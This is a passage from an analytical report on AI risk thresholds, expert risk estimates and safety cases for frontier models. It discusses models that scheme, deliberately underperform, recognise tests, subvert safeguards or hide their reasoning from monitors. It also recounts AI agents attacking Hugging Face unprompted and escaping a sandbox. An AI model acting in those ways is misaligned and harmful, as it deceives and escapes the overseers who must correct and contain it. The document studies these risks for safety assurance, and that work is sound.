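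Human experts assessed only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional experts. When the team tested this method on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. Once these estimates were multiplied together, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

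According to the estimates, the best models of late 2025 increased the risk in seven scenarios and reduced it in two. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also identify an error in how the model stated its uncertainty. For quantities, the study calculates the average as the lowest value plus four times the best guess plus the highest value, all divided by six. Suppose the baseline for a factor has a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 2 and a highest value of 20, which gives an average of 4.8. If the simulated expert thinks AI raises the best guess to 2.2, but gives a range of only 1.5 to 3, the average falls to 2.2. The calculated risk has then more than halved, although the expert thought that AI helped. (These figures are invented.)

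The researchers also assumed that attackers could get past a model's safeguards and that defenders would not improve, which makes the estimates too high if either assumption is wrong. They did not include entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the estimates too low. At the time of the simulations, the best models solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The researchers estimated a considerably higher risk from a hypothetical model that could solve all of them. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so the hypothetical case may now be more relevant.

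### Forecasts of epidemics

Biological attacks are rarer, and a limit is harder to set. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that this is why researchers mostly measure how much a model helps people with a task rather than estimate the risk of an attack.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Leading models now outperform expert virologists on a test of that kind, so the condition is at least partly met.

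The median does not show how much the experts disagreed, and nobody can check a forecast like this against a record of past epidemics. The fivefold increase may be more trustworthy than either figure, because an expert who is generally too pessimistic will overstate both. However, a risk threshold applies to the individual figures rather than to the increase.

### When the range contains the limit

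Suppose that a developer wants to estimate how often people using its model will cause an attack that kills at least 1,000. It estimates ten attempts a year, a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 1 in 100 chance that a successful attack kills that many. All the figures are invented. The product is

10 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 a year.

Now suppose that each factor could be ten times higher or lower. On a logarithmic scale to base 10, each has an error of 1 in either direction. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, so the product has an error of

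√(1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 1.73,

and 10 to the power of 1.73 is about 54. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 540,000 to 1 in 185 a year. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, it falls inside this range, and the estimate cannot settle whether the model complies. Better data on a single factor would help only a little: if the developer could narrow the number of attempts to within a factor of two, the product would still be uncertain by a factor of 28. And the errors may not be independent. If the developer has underestimated the model's ability, all three factors are probably too low, and in the worst case the product is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

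The developer must also choose which number from the distribution to compare with the limit. If the tenfold ranges are 90% ranges and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average rate is about 19 times the central estimate, or roughly 1 in 530, because a few very high possible rates pull it up. The central estimate is then below a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the average is above it. Real experts' estimates can also be skewed this way. In the ransomware scenario, the average of the human experts' distribution was above the range containing the middle half of the results. A risk threshold is therefore incomplete unless it states whether it applies to the average, the median or some more cautious value.

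### The choice of baseline

People attacked computers and feared engineered epidemics long before language models existed. If HSE's Canvey Island limit is extended in proportion to deaths, an accident that kills 100,000 people should happen less than once in 10 million years. The median expert's forecast of 0.3% a year, without any contribution from AI, is 30,000 times higher, although it covers the whole world and HSE's limit covers a single industrial site. A limit on total risk would therefore forbid every model, including harmless ones.

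For dangers like these, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk, the increase in risk that a model causes. They want it measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. They note, however, that the right baseline is often unclear. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% without AI, 1.8% with the models already on the market, and 2% after a new model's release. If the limit is an increase of half a percentage point, the new model exceeds it when compared with a world without AI but is well within it when compared with today.

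The second comparison is appealing because withholding the new model would prevent only the last 0.2 points, but it lets small increases add up. If five developers each release a model that adds 0.4 points, every release passes and the total risk rises by two points. OpenAI avoids this in its biological tiers by always comparing with the tools of 2021. The comparison also fails when two companies release equally dangerous models that attackers can use interchangeably. Removing either one would prevent nothing, because attackers would switch to the other, so each company can truthfully claim a marginal risk of zero even though the two models together cause all of the increase. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a company may count its competitors' expected releases in the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

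A fixed baseline prevents risk from accumulating unnoticed, but it holds the latest developer responsible for danger that others created. A regulator could instead limit the total increase in risk since a fixed date and divide the allowed increase among developers, as aviation authorities divided their allowance among 100 failure conditions. Someone would have to decide each company's share, since the companies have no reason to agree on the shares themselves.

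### When the possible loss is extinction

Expected-value reasoning multiplies the size of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It works well for frequent, moderate harms. But extinction is so large a harm that it can outweigh everything else in the sum, even if it is very unlikely. A one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people counts as 8,000 expected deaths, so it would outweigh a medical advance that was certain to save 5,000 lives.

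If the calculation also includes people who would otherwise have been born later, the effect is much larger. With 100 trillion future people (an invented number), a one in a billion chance of extinction outweighs 100,000 lives today. If there is no upper limit on how much a future could be worth, then no probability above zero is small enough to ignore. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many regard it as a reason to distrust the method in such cases. The same method can also support releasing a model. A developer might claim that its model reduces the chance of extinction from a pandemic by two in a million, which would more than cancel the one in a million it adds. The decision then depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can measure.

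An absolute limit avoids the multiplication by setting a maximum probability whatever the benefits. But existing rules are a poor guide to what that maximum should be. Even for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite. The Dutch nuclear rule requires an accident with ten times the deaths to be a hundred times rarer. Extended to 8 billion deaths, which its writers surely never intended, the rule would allow a probability of about 10⁻²³ a year. No evidence could show that an AI model meets that limit. A government would have to set the limit for extinction separately, as a political decision.

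ALARP also sets an absolute limit on risk, but even below that limit the developer must weigh the cost of each further safeguard against the gain. The gain is the reduction in probability multiplied by the severity of the harm, so a large enough loss again dominates the result. At HSE's £1 million per death, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth £8 billion. One advantage of ALARP is that the developer can compare some safeguards without knowing the probability of harm. If two safeguards cost the same and one halves the risk while the other cuts it by a tenth, the developer can choose the first.

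The three approaches can be compared using a hypothetical AI model that would save 5,000 lives a year. Its developer estimates a one-in-a-million chance each year that the model causes human extinction, with an uncertainty of a factor of 54 in either direction. The developer could halve that chance with a safeguard that costs £2 billion a year.

| Criterion | If the chance is 1 in 54 million | If it is 1 in 1 million | If it is 1 in 18,500 |
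|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, before the safeguard | Release: 150 expected deaths against 5,000 lives saved | Do not release: 8,000 deaths | Do not release: 432,000 deaths |
| Absolute limit of 1 in 100,000 a year | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| ALARP duty to add the safeguard | Probably not required: it costs 27 times its value | Required | Required |

The verdict under each criterion depends on which estimate in the range is used, so a better estimate is needed whichever criterion is chosen. The absolute limit still seems the most defensible ceiling for extinction risk, because neither a promised benefit nor an assumption about future generations can raise it. It gives the developer no reason to reduce the risk below the limit, but adding ALARP would.

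### Whether developers should publish probabilities

Developers already act on some belief about these probabilities when they train and release models. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer ask each developer to publish the total risk it thinks it is causing, how reliable its safeguards are, how often its tests miss a danger, how much residual risk it will accept, and how it arrived at each figure. They wrote the essay in their own names for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI. None of the five company frameworks they reviewed, which date from 2023 to early 2025, described a process for producing such probabilities.

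Collman and colleagues' best example is Anthropic's past decision to leave highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. They argue that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would have justified leaving it out, but a lack of understanding does not. This seems right, because a poorly understood danger could be large, and a company that continues anyway is treating it as small.

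They anticipate the objection that critics would call the published numbers wrong, and reply that drawing such criticism is largely the purpose of publishing them. The pilot study on malware supports this, since the experts' disagreement came to light only because they had to give percentages. The disagreement might have gone unnoticed if they had all written "moderate".

A more serious objection is false precision. A reader who sees "1 in 10,000" can't tell whether it came from thousands of tests or from a meeting, and may trust it too much in either case. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that the subjective process lets them do so with "an added veneer of plausibility". In the invented example, a company that wanted to pass could halve each factor without any reviewer being able to prove the new values wrong, and the final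 estimate would fall by a factor of eight.

Publishing the range and the reasoning answers much of this objection, because few people would mistake "between 1 in 540,000 and 1 in 185" for a measurement. To make manipulation harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps in the chain of events leading to harm, so that nobody can control the overall estimate. But people who each see only one step may miss a cause that affects several.

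Numerical estimates are least useful for dangers that nobody has thought of. Collman and colleagues want the total risk estimate to include them, and predict that honest figures would show that continuing development is reckless. But they already believe that extinction-level disaster is very likely, and a developer who believes the opposite could publish a tiny figure with equally little data behind it. The figures would at least show what each side believes, and a regulator could hold a company to the limit it had stated.

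Some links can be tested, and forecasts about them can then be scored. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how experts and forecasters predicted the trial's results. After participants saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range. This is encouraging if the results persuaded them, but seeing one another's forecasts may also have had an effect. In the malware pilot, members of each of the two groups moved towards agreement after only a discussion, and the two groups moved towards different answers.

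## How safety arguments for AI are built and how much confidence they earn

Developers need an argument to get from a risk estimate or a test score to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts these arguments into four types. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the developer claims that the safeguards around the model would prevent it from causing one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model behaves well even though it could do great harm. In a deference argument, the developer relies on a credible AI adviser's judgment that the system is safe, so someone must already have shown that the adviser deserves trust.

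Suppose a developer wants to show that its model won't help criminals shut down a water company. It could show that the model fails at the necessary hacking, that filters reliably block the criminals' requests, or that the model would refuse even without filters. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need the second and third types of argument as models become more powerful, because the first, an inability argument, no longer holds once a model acquires the skill. OpenAI can hardly argue that GPT-6 Astra is unable to hack, because it has rated the model Critical for cybersecurity.

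### The cyber inability template

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out in full an inability argument about hacking. They chose this type of argument because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers were already relying on it, often implicitly.

| Part of the argument | What the developer claims | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Releasing the system poses no unacceptable risk | Separate cases for hacking, weapons, loss of control and other dangers |
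| Cyber risk | Neither conventional nor novel attacks pose an unacceptable risk | Tests for conventional attacks, monitoring for novel ones |
| Risk models | The system cannot enable the conventional attacks that matter | Expert analysis of attackers, methods and targets |
| Test tasks | The system does too badly on stand-in tasks to help with each attack | **Test scores** |
| Adequacy of the tasks | Doing badly on the tasks means being unable to help with the attack | Experiments with people, expert opinion |
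| Setups | Evaluators tried the system in every relevant way | Expert opinion |
| Result | The system scored below the threshold in each setup | **Test scores**, independent review |
| Elicitation | Evaluators brought out as much ability as the attack calls for | Records of prompts, tools and extra training |

Goemans and colleagues state the top-level acceptance criterion in words, because they thought that connecting test scores to a numerical limit on risk would imply a rigour that nobody could yet achieve. They leave someone outside the safety case to decide how much risk is acceptable given the system's benefits. The developer must show that dangers which are each acceptable alone don't add up to an unacceptable total. They expect the developer to rely on governments and other third parties for this.

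Dividing cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks covers every attack by definition, but nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer instead offers evidence that it monitors for them, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and could take the system offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues record two defeaters, or reasons to doubt this argument. Harm could spread before anyone noticed it, especially from a model that people had downloaded, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

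Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the template attaches evidence directly to a claim, without an argument. The notation that Goemans and colleagues use permits this when the step from evidence to claim is obvious, but here it isn't. A monitoring policy doesn't show that a company watching for trouble would act in time. OpenAI's staff, for example, received an alert weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and let the evaluation continue.

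For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a person with no security training uses the system to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The system's help is dangerous if it makes that person as effective as someone in the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The developer must test at least the easiest attacks that could do serious harm, on the reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This shortcut is useful, but it relies on the same tasks being hard for AI systems and for people. A model might fail at a routine task and still be able to reproduce an obscure technique from its training data.

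The test tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set covers finding flaws and another exploiting them. To choose the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well people at each tier do with only internet search to help them.

Suppose, using invented figures, that untrained people solve 10% of the tasks in an experiment, apprentices solve 40%, and untrained people who use the model solve 35%. The model passes because its users score below the apprentices. But if these apprentices were unusually good, and typical ones would solve only 30%, the model should have failed. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation and work under different constraints. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks that the model does badly on.

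The score is direct evidence only that the model stayed below the pass mark in one setup. All the developer's claims about conventional attacks depend on that score, but it is not evidence that the tasks resemble real attacks or that the pass mark is right.

How thoroughly evaluators must elicit a model's abilities depends on the attacker. If the attacker is sophisticated, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort yields little. Even then, a hostile government might train the model on a private database of software flaws that the evaluators have never seen, so Goemans and colleagues suggest a cautious pass mark. Extra training on examples of success can also reveal a model that deliberately underperforms, although it may not work if the examples are poor. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered such deception very unlikely in the models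 then available.

The argument also assumes, without evidence, that evaluators have thought of every relevant aspect of the tasks and every important way their tests could underestimate the model. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases. Their own template illustrates this problem. It covers people who use a model to attack, but they left systems that act alone for later research because such abilities were still speculative. In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

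### What arguments about trust still lack

A developer who wants to argue that a model is trustworthy has to rule out scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, divide the risk into three factors:

P(unacceptable outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(it causes the outcome, if it does).

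Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 1% for the three factors gives 1 in 2,000. Balesni and colleagues think current methods would very likely produce wrong numbers, and offer the formula as a way to organise the reasoning. A developer could argue that the model can't reason about its situation well enough to scheme, that it couldn't do serious harm if it tried, or that safeguards would stop it. Arguments that the model can be trusted concern the middle factor, and Balesni and colleagues allow them only a supporting role because the science behind them is too new.

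Part of the difficulty is that a scheming model would try to pass any test for scheming. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model schemes. An honest model passes the test 99% of the time, and a scheming model passes 90% of the time because it usually recognises the test. After a pass, the chance that the model schemes is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%,

which is hardly an improvement. If scheming models passed only 1% of the time, a pass would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. The value of the test depends almost entirely on how often a scheming model would pass it, and developers have few confirmed schemers on which to measure that.

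*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) bases its argument mainly on a theory of training instead of test results. It considers a company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research, where the danger is that the model sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, and a human judge's verdict determines their rewards. If lying is a losing strategy because the opponent can expose it, training should make the systems honest.

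The company would have to defend four claims: that training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play, that debaters who play that well rarely give wrong answers, that the error rate stays low while the model is in use because training continues, and that the company can tolerate errors at that rate.

Most of these have gaps in their support. A model could deliberately avoid trying certain strong arguments, so that training never rewards them and the debate never reaches its best play. Buhl and colleagues want a guarantee against this and have ideas for getting one, but no working method. A dishonest debater might also win with an argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. To prevent this, Buhl and colleagues rely on a new form of debate in which one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. In experiments, debate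 has helped judges when the debaters know things the judges don't, but so far not when the debaters have little or no such advantage.

The last claim depends on how the company uses the model. To take invented figures, if a single decision can cost the company at most £1,000 and the model makes 200 decisions before retraining corrects a fault, the fault can cost at most £200,000. To limit losses from mistakes, Buhl and colleagues put the copy of the model that runs experiments in a data centre with no outside connection. The copy works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The bound doesn't help when one decision could be a catastrophe. It also depends on the isolation holding, and the isolation of OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument from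 their sketch.

### Safety arguments that companies make

Anthropic also published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It wrote that a case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it set no target and gave no bounds. Its later risk reports end in a verbal grade. In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 did not have consistent dangerous goals and could not carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. METR reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, though it did not accept every part of the argument. The claim about ability gets weaker as models become more capable, so the reports must rely increasingly on what Anthropic knows about a model's goals and how well the company can catch misbehaviour.

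OpenAI has gone further towards requiring safety cases. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that a safety case for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

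The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many practical guidelines, including better checks on training data, repeated attempts to break out of the company's own sandboxes, and tamper-proof records of what agents did. Under the guidelines, developers should also track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which further work must stop. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well.

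Under other guidelines, reported in the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert within a set time.

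Pausing automatically when nobody answers an alert is a sensible rule, but it would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because the on-call staff did respond to the alert. OpenAI has other protections against a repeat, but this one works only if the people who receive the alert judge it correctly or don't answer.

The guidelines are also closer to a list of good practices than to an argument. Following all of them would not establish how dangerous the run was or why the remaining risk was acceptable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he would welcome full adoption of the guidelines but doesn't think they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on lists of risks.

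By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the system that contains them. It says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

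Outsiders have begun to examine some of the claims. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models and safeguards, work it describes as complementing its safety cases. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is to spend four months on four claims, listed in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
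- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

These parts of a trustworthiness argument depend on one another. If a model could hide its reasoning, clean tests and a clean record of internal use would mean much less, so the claim about detection deserves the most scrutiny. Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz considers the assessors credible but says their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged.

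### Assuring the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, accept that AI developers should write safety cases. But they complain that AI researchers justify the idea by its record in nuclear power and aviation, then leave out much of what engineers in those industries do. In most proposals, a developer finishes a model, looks for dangerous behaviour and, if it finds none, argues that release is safe. Engineers would start the safety case before development and continue it until the system went out of service.

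They sketch such a case for the risk that a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer starts from the cause of the hazard, which is relevant knowledge in the training data. There is too much data to remove all of that knowledge, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds safeguards for those that still get through. At each step it records the risk that remains and any new risk it has created. For example, training a model on human preferences can make it flatter its users, and a named person has to decide whether to accept that.

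This criticism is fair to the cyber template, which Goemans and colleagues limited to release decisions, but less fair to the work on scheming. Balesni and colleagues discuss models that poison their successors' training data or produce subtly flawed safety research, and they say a comprehensive case must cover training and internal use. Events have since supported both groups. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) notes that risks now emerge during development. OpenAI's September guidelines apply to training, but they cover only reinforcement learning and do not address deployment.

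AI developers who start earlier still lack the knowledge that an engineer would use. An aircraft designer who thickens a wing spar can calculate how much stronger the wing becomes, while an AI developer who changes the training data usually has to test the finished model to see the effect. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student in the York group, doubts that anyone yet knows how to apply the group's methods to highly capable AI. Assurance engineers first define the system's boundary and operating conditions, and they usually consider harm from intended use rather than deliberate misuse. Long argues that with advanced AI these steps quickly run into unsolved scientific problems.

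### Cases written to reach a conclusion

Safety cases have failed in older industries too. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the crash, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades, and they treated the work largely as paperwork.

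Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sees this as a general weakness. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is. A hazard analyst instead looks for ways the system could cause harm. Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" to change the writers' attitude. Feakins and colleagues report that authorities including the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected that idea.

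Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, raises a related objection to safety cases for AI. As Feakins and colleagues summarise it, he thinks that writing them harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the AI version of the practice. Engineers call the bad version "paper safety", a document written only to approve a decision already made.

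That reply distinguishes good practice from bad but doesn't explain how to achieve good practice. The Nimrod's safety case came from an industry with long experience of the method. A company that needs its safety case approved before it can train its next model has a strong reason to write a favourable one, whenever it starts. Independent reviewers can help, particularly if their job is to look for reasons to doubt the case, but reviewers on the Nimrod programme also missed the danger.

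The newest objection is to using safety cases to decide how fast AI should advance. Under one popular proposal, a company would have to halt development if outside auditors found its safety argument unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to face great pressure to let companies continue, and to end up approving dangerous work. He also points out that a safety case for a deployment leaves out other dangers, such as someone stealing a company's methods and using them recklessly.

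Westover's claim about the state of knowledge agrees with what Balesni et al. and Buhl et al. concede about their own sketches. That doesn't mean safety cases would let everything through, because the burden of proof is on the developer and a reviewer who found no compelling case would have to refuse. Westover is in effect predicting that reviewers would not dare to refuse. If he is right, a rule that needs no judgement about safety would be harder to evade. For example, he suggests forbidding companies to use a model for AI research until it is six months old.

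### Putting a number on confidence

Goemans and colleagues write each claim in their template as simply true or false, although a developer would be more confident of some than of others. They suggest assigning a probability to every claim and combining the probabilities up to the top of the argument. Suppose an argument needs ten claims, and a reviewer is 95% confident of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

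0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of ten claims and the claims are not independent, the probability that all ten are true could be anything from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if one shared mistake would make all ten claims false together, because then there is only one 5% risk. It is 50% if no two claims can be false at once, because the ten 5% risks add up. The reviewer's ten numbers are the same in every case, so to narrow the range, the reviewer would have to know how errors in one claim relate to errors in another, which is usually harder to judge than the claims themselves.

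Dependence has the opposite effect when a developer offers several arguments and only one has to succeed, because it makes them more likely to fail together. Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could together make a decent case, even if each is flawed. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%. But if both assume that monitors can read a model's reasoning, and that assumption is the only source of doubt in either, the chance that both are unsound is 10%.

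In a 2017 paper, NASA engineers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. They found that proponents usually offered an example in which the result looked plausible, rather than an experiment or a historical check. Graydon and Holloway constructed cases in which the methods gave implausible results, and concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

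Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, puts more weight on defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim. A writer or reviewer records each one, and the writer must then rebut it, change the case, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. For the cyber template, one defeater is that a hostile government could train the model on private data. The developer might respond by lowering the pass mark, and a reviewer could then ask for evidence that the new mark is low enough. The aim is a case so thorough that no credible new information would overturn it. Once the logic is sound, the writer can use probabilities as a further check.

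Looking for defeaters counters confirmation bias because it makes finding fault with the case part of the work. But the number resolved is weak evidence of how many nobody has thought of. A case with 200 resolved defeaters may have had more diligent reviewers than a case with 20, or it may have been worse to begin with.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried Assurance 2.0 on a cyber inability argument. They found confidence difficult to quantify, but trying to do so helped improve the safety case. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models play a panel of experts who judge the lowest-level claims. Simulated experts who share a blind spot can still agree on a wrong estimate. Their method for prioritizing which defeaters to investigate seems more immediately useful, since it can help even when the probabilities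 are rough.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A system can be safe even if a claim in its safety case is false. For example, a cyber test might be a poor stand-in for real attacks, but the model might be bad at real attacks anyway. So a 60% chance that the argument is sound does not mean the system has a 60% chance of being safe, and a reviewer also has to consider what happens if the argument fails.

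Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out the consequences for very small risks in a 2010 paper. They were interested in claims such as the assurance that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. The total probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound).

Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

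P(harm) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about 1 in 100,000. (All of these inputs are invented.) That is 10,000 times the risk that the developer claimed, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. If the developer did more analysis of the same kind and lowered its claim to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change. To bring the total down to about one in a billion, the reviewer would need to put the chance of a serious flaw well below 1 in 10 million.

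AI safety cases are far from that standard. The argument with ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim. If any false claim meant a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe, the total chance of catastrophe would be at least 1 in 250. That assumption is pessimistic, since many false claims would do no damage, and a weak model would have a tiny chance of causing catastrophe even if the argument were wrong. But for a model with dangerous abilities, a reviewer can't assume that a failed argument is harmless.

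A developer can lower this floor by adding a second argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound and the two are independent, the floor falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million. The developer can also reduce the harm a mistake would cause by giving the model to fewer people, connecting it to fewer tools, or keeping a quick way to switch it off. These measures are useful even when nobody knows which claim is false.

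Engineers can also make mistakes in their calculations for aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which restricts how low a risk those calculations can establish. But aviation authorities can check the method against decades of service.

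## Using a threshold in a decision under uncertainty

Reviewers are rarely certain about a safety case, but someone still has to decide whether to release the model. A threshold can serve as a trigger for closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards, a bar that blocks release, or a certificate that permits it. A test result may be strong enough to justify more scrutiny or safeguards but far too weak to justify release.

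### Triggers, bars and certificates

A trigger needs the least evidence, because a false alarm usually wastes only time and money. OpenAI, for example, tightened its controls while still unsure whether Astra had reached the Critical level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), these controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all of Astra's tool use, which adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. If Astra had been below Critical, OpenAI would have lost some computing and a few weeks of research.

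Blocking a release requires good evidence that the model fails one requirement. Suppose a company will release a model only if the model cannot escape from its sandbox. One repeatable escape is enough to block the release, but a thousand failed attempts to escape don't prove that the sandbox is secure, because the next attempt may use a different method.

Certifying a system as safe requires evidence that it meets every requirement. The developer has to show that it has found the serious hazards, that its tests resemble real use, that the safeguards work and that the threshold is acceptable. If release depends on ten requirements, failing any one is enough to prevent it, but approval requires passing all ten.

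Failing a test also tends to be more informative than passing it, because many errors in AI tests make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators may not bring out everything the model can do, or the model may recognise the test and behave well. Neither error is likely to lead to a false report of an escape. A failure can still be a mistake, for example when a faulty grader rejects correct answers. A developer should be able to challenge a failure on those grounds, but a successful challenge only shows that the test needs repair. The developer then has to run the repaired test, since the model has not yet passed.

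### Guard bands

Laboratories that check products against legal limits have long had rules for imperfect measurements. The main international guide, JCGM 106, is also available from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). Its examples of measured properties include the concentration of mercury in industrial waste water. *Decision Rule Guidance* (2024) defines a guard band as the interval between the limit on the true value and the limit on the measured value.

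In an invented example, the law allows 10 micrograms of mercury per litre, and a laboratory's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the laboratory passes every reading below 10, it will pass a sample that reads 9.9, although with no other information about the sample there is a 42% chance that its true concentration is over the limit. If the laboratory subtracts a guard band of 0.82 from the limit, it passes only readings up to 9.18, and the chance that a passing sample is over the limit is at most 5%. It can also choose the largest chance of a wrong pass that it will accept and calculate the guard band from that. *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from the British accreditation body UKAS, includes worked examples of this kind.

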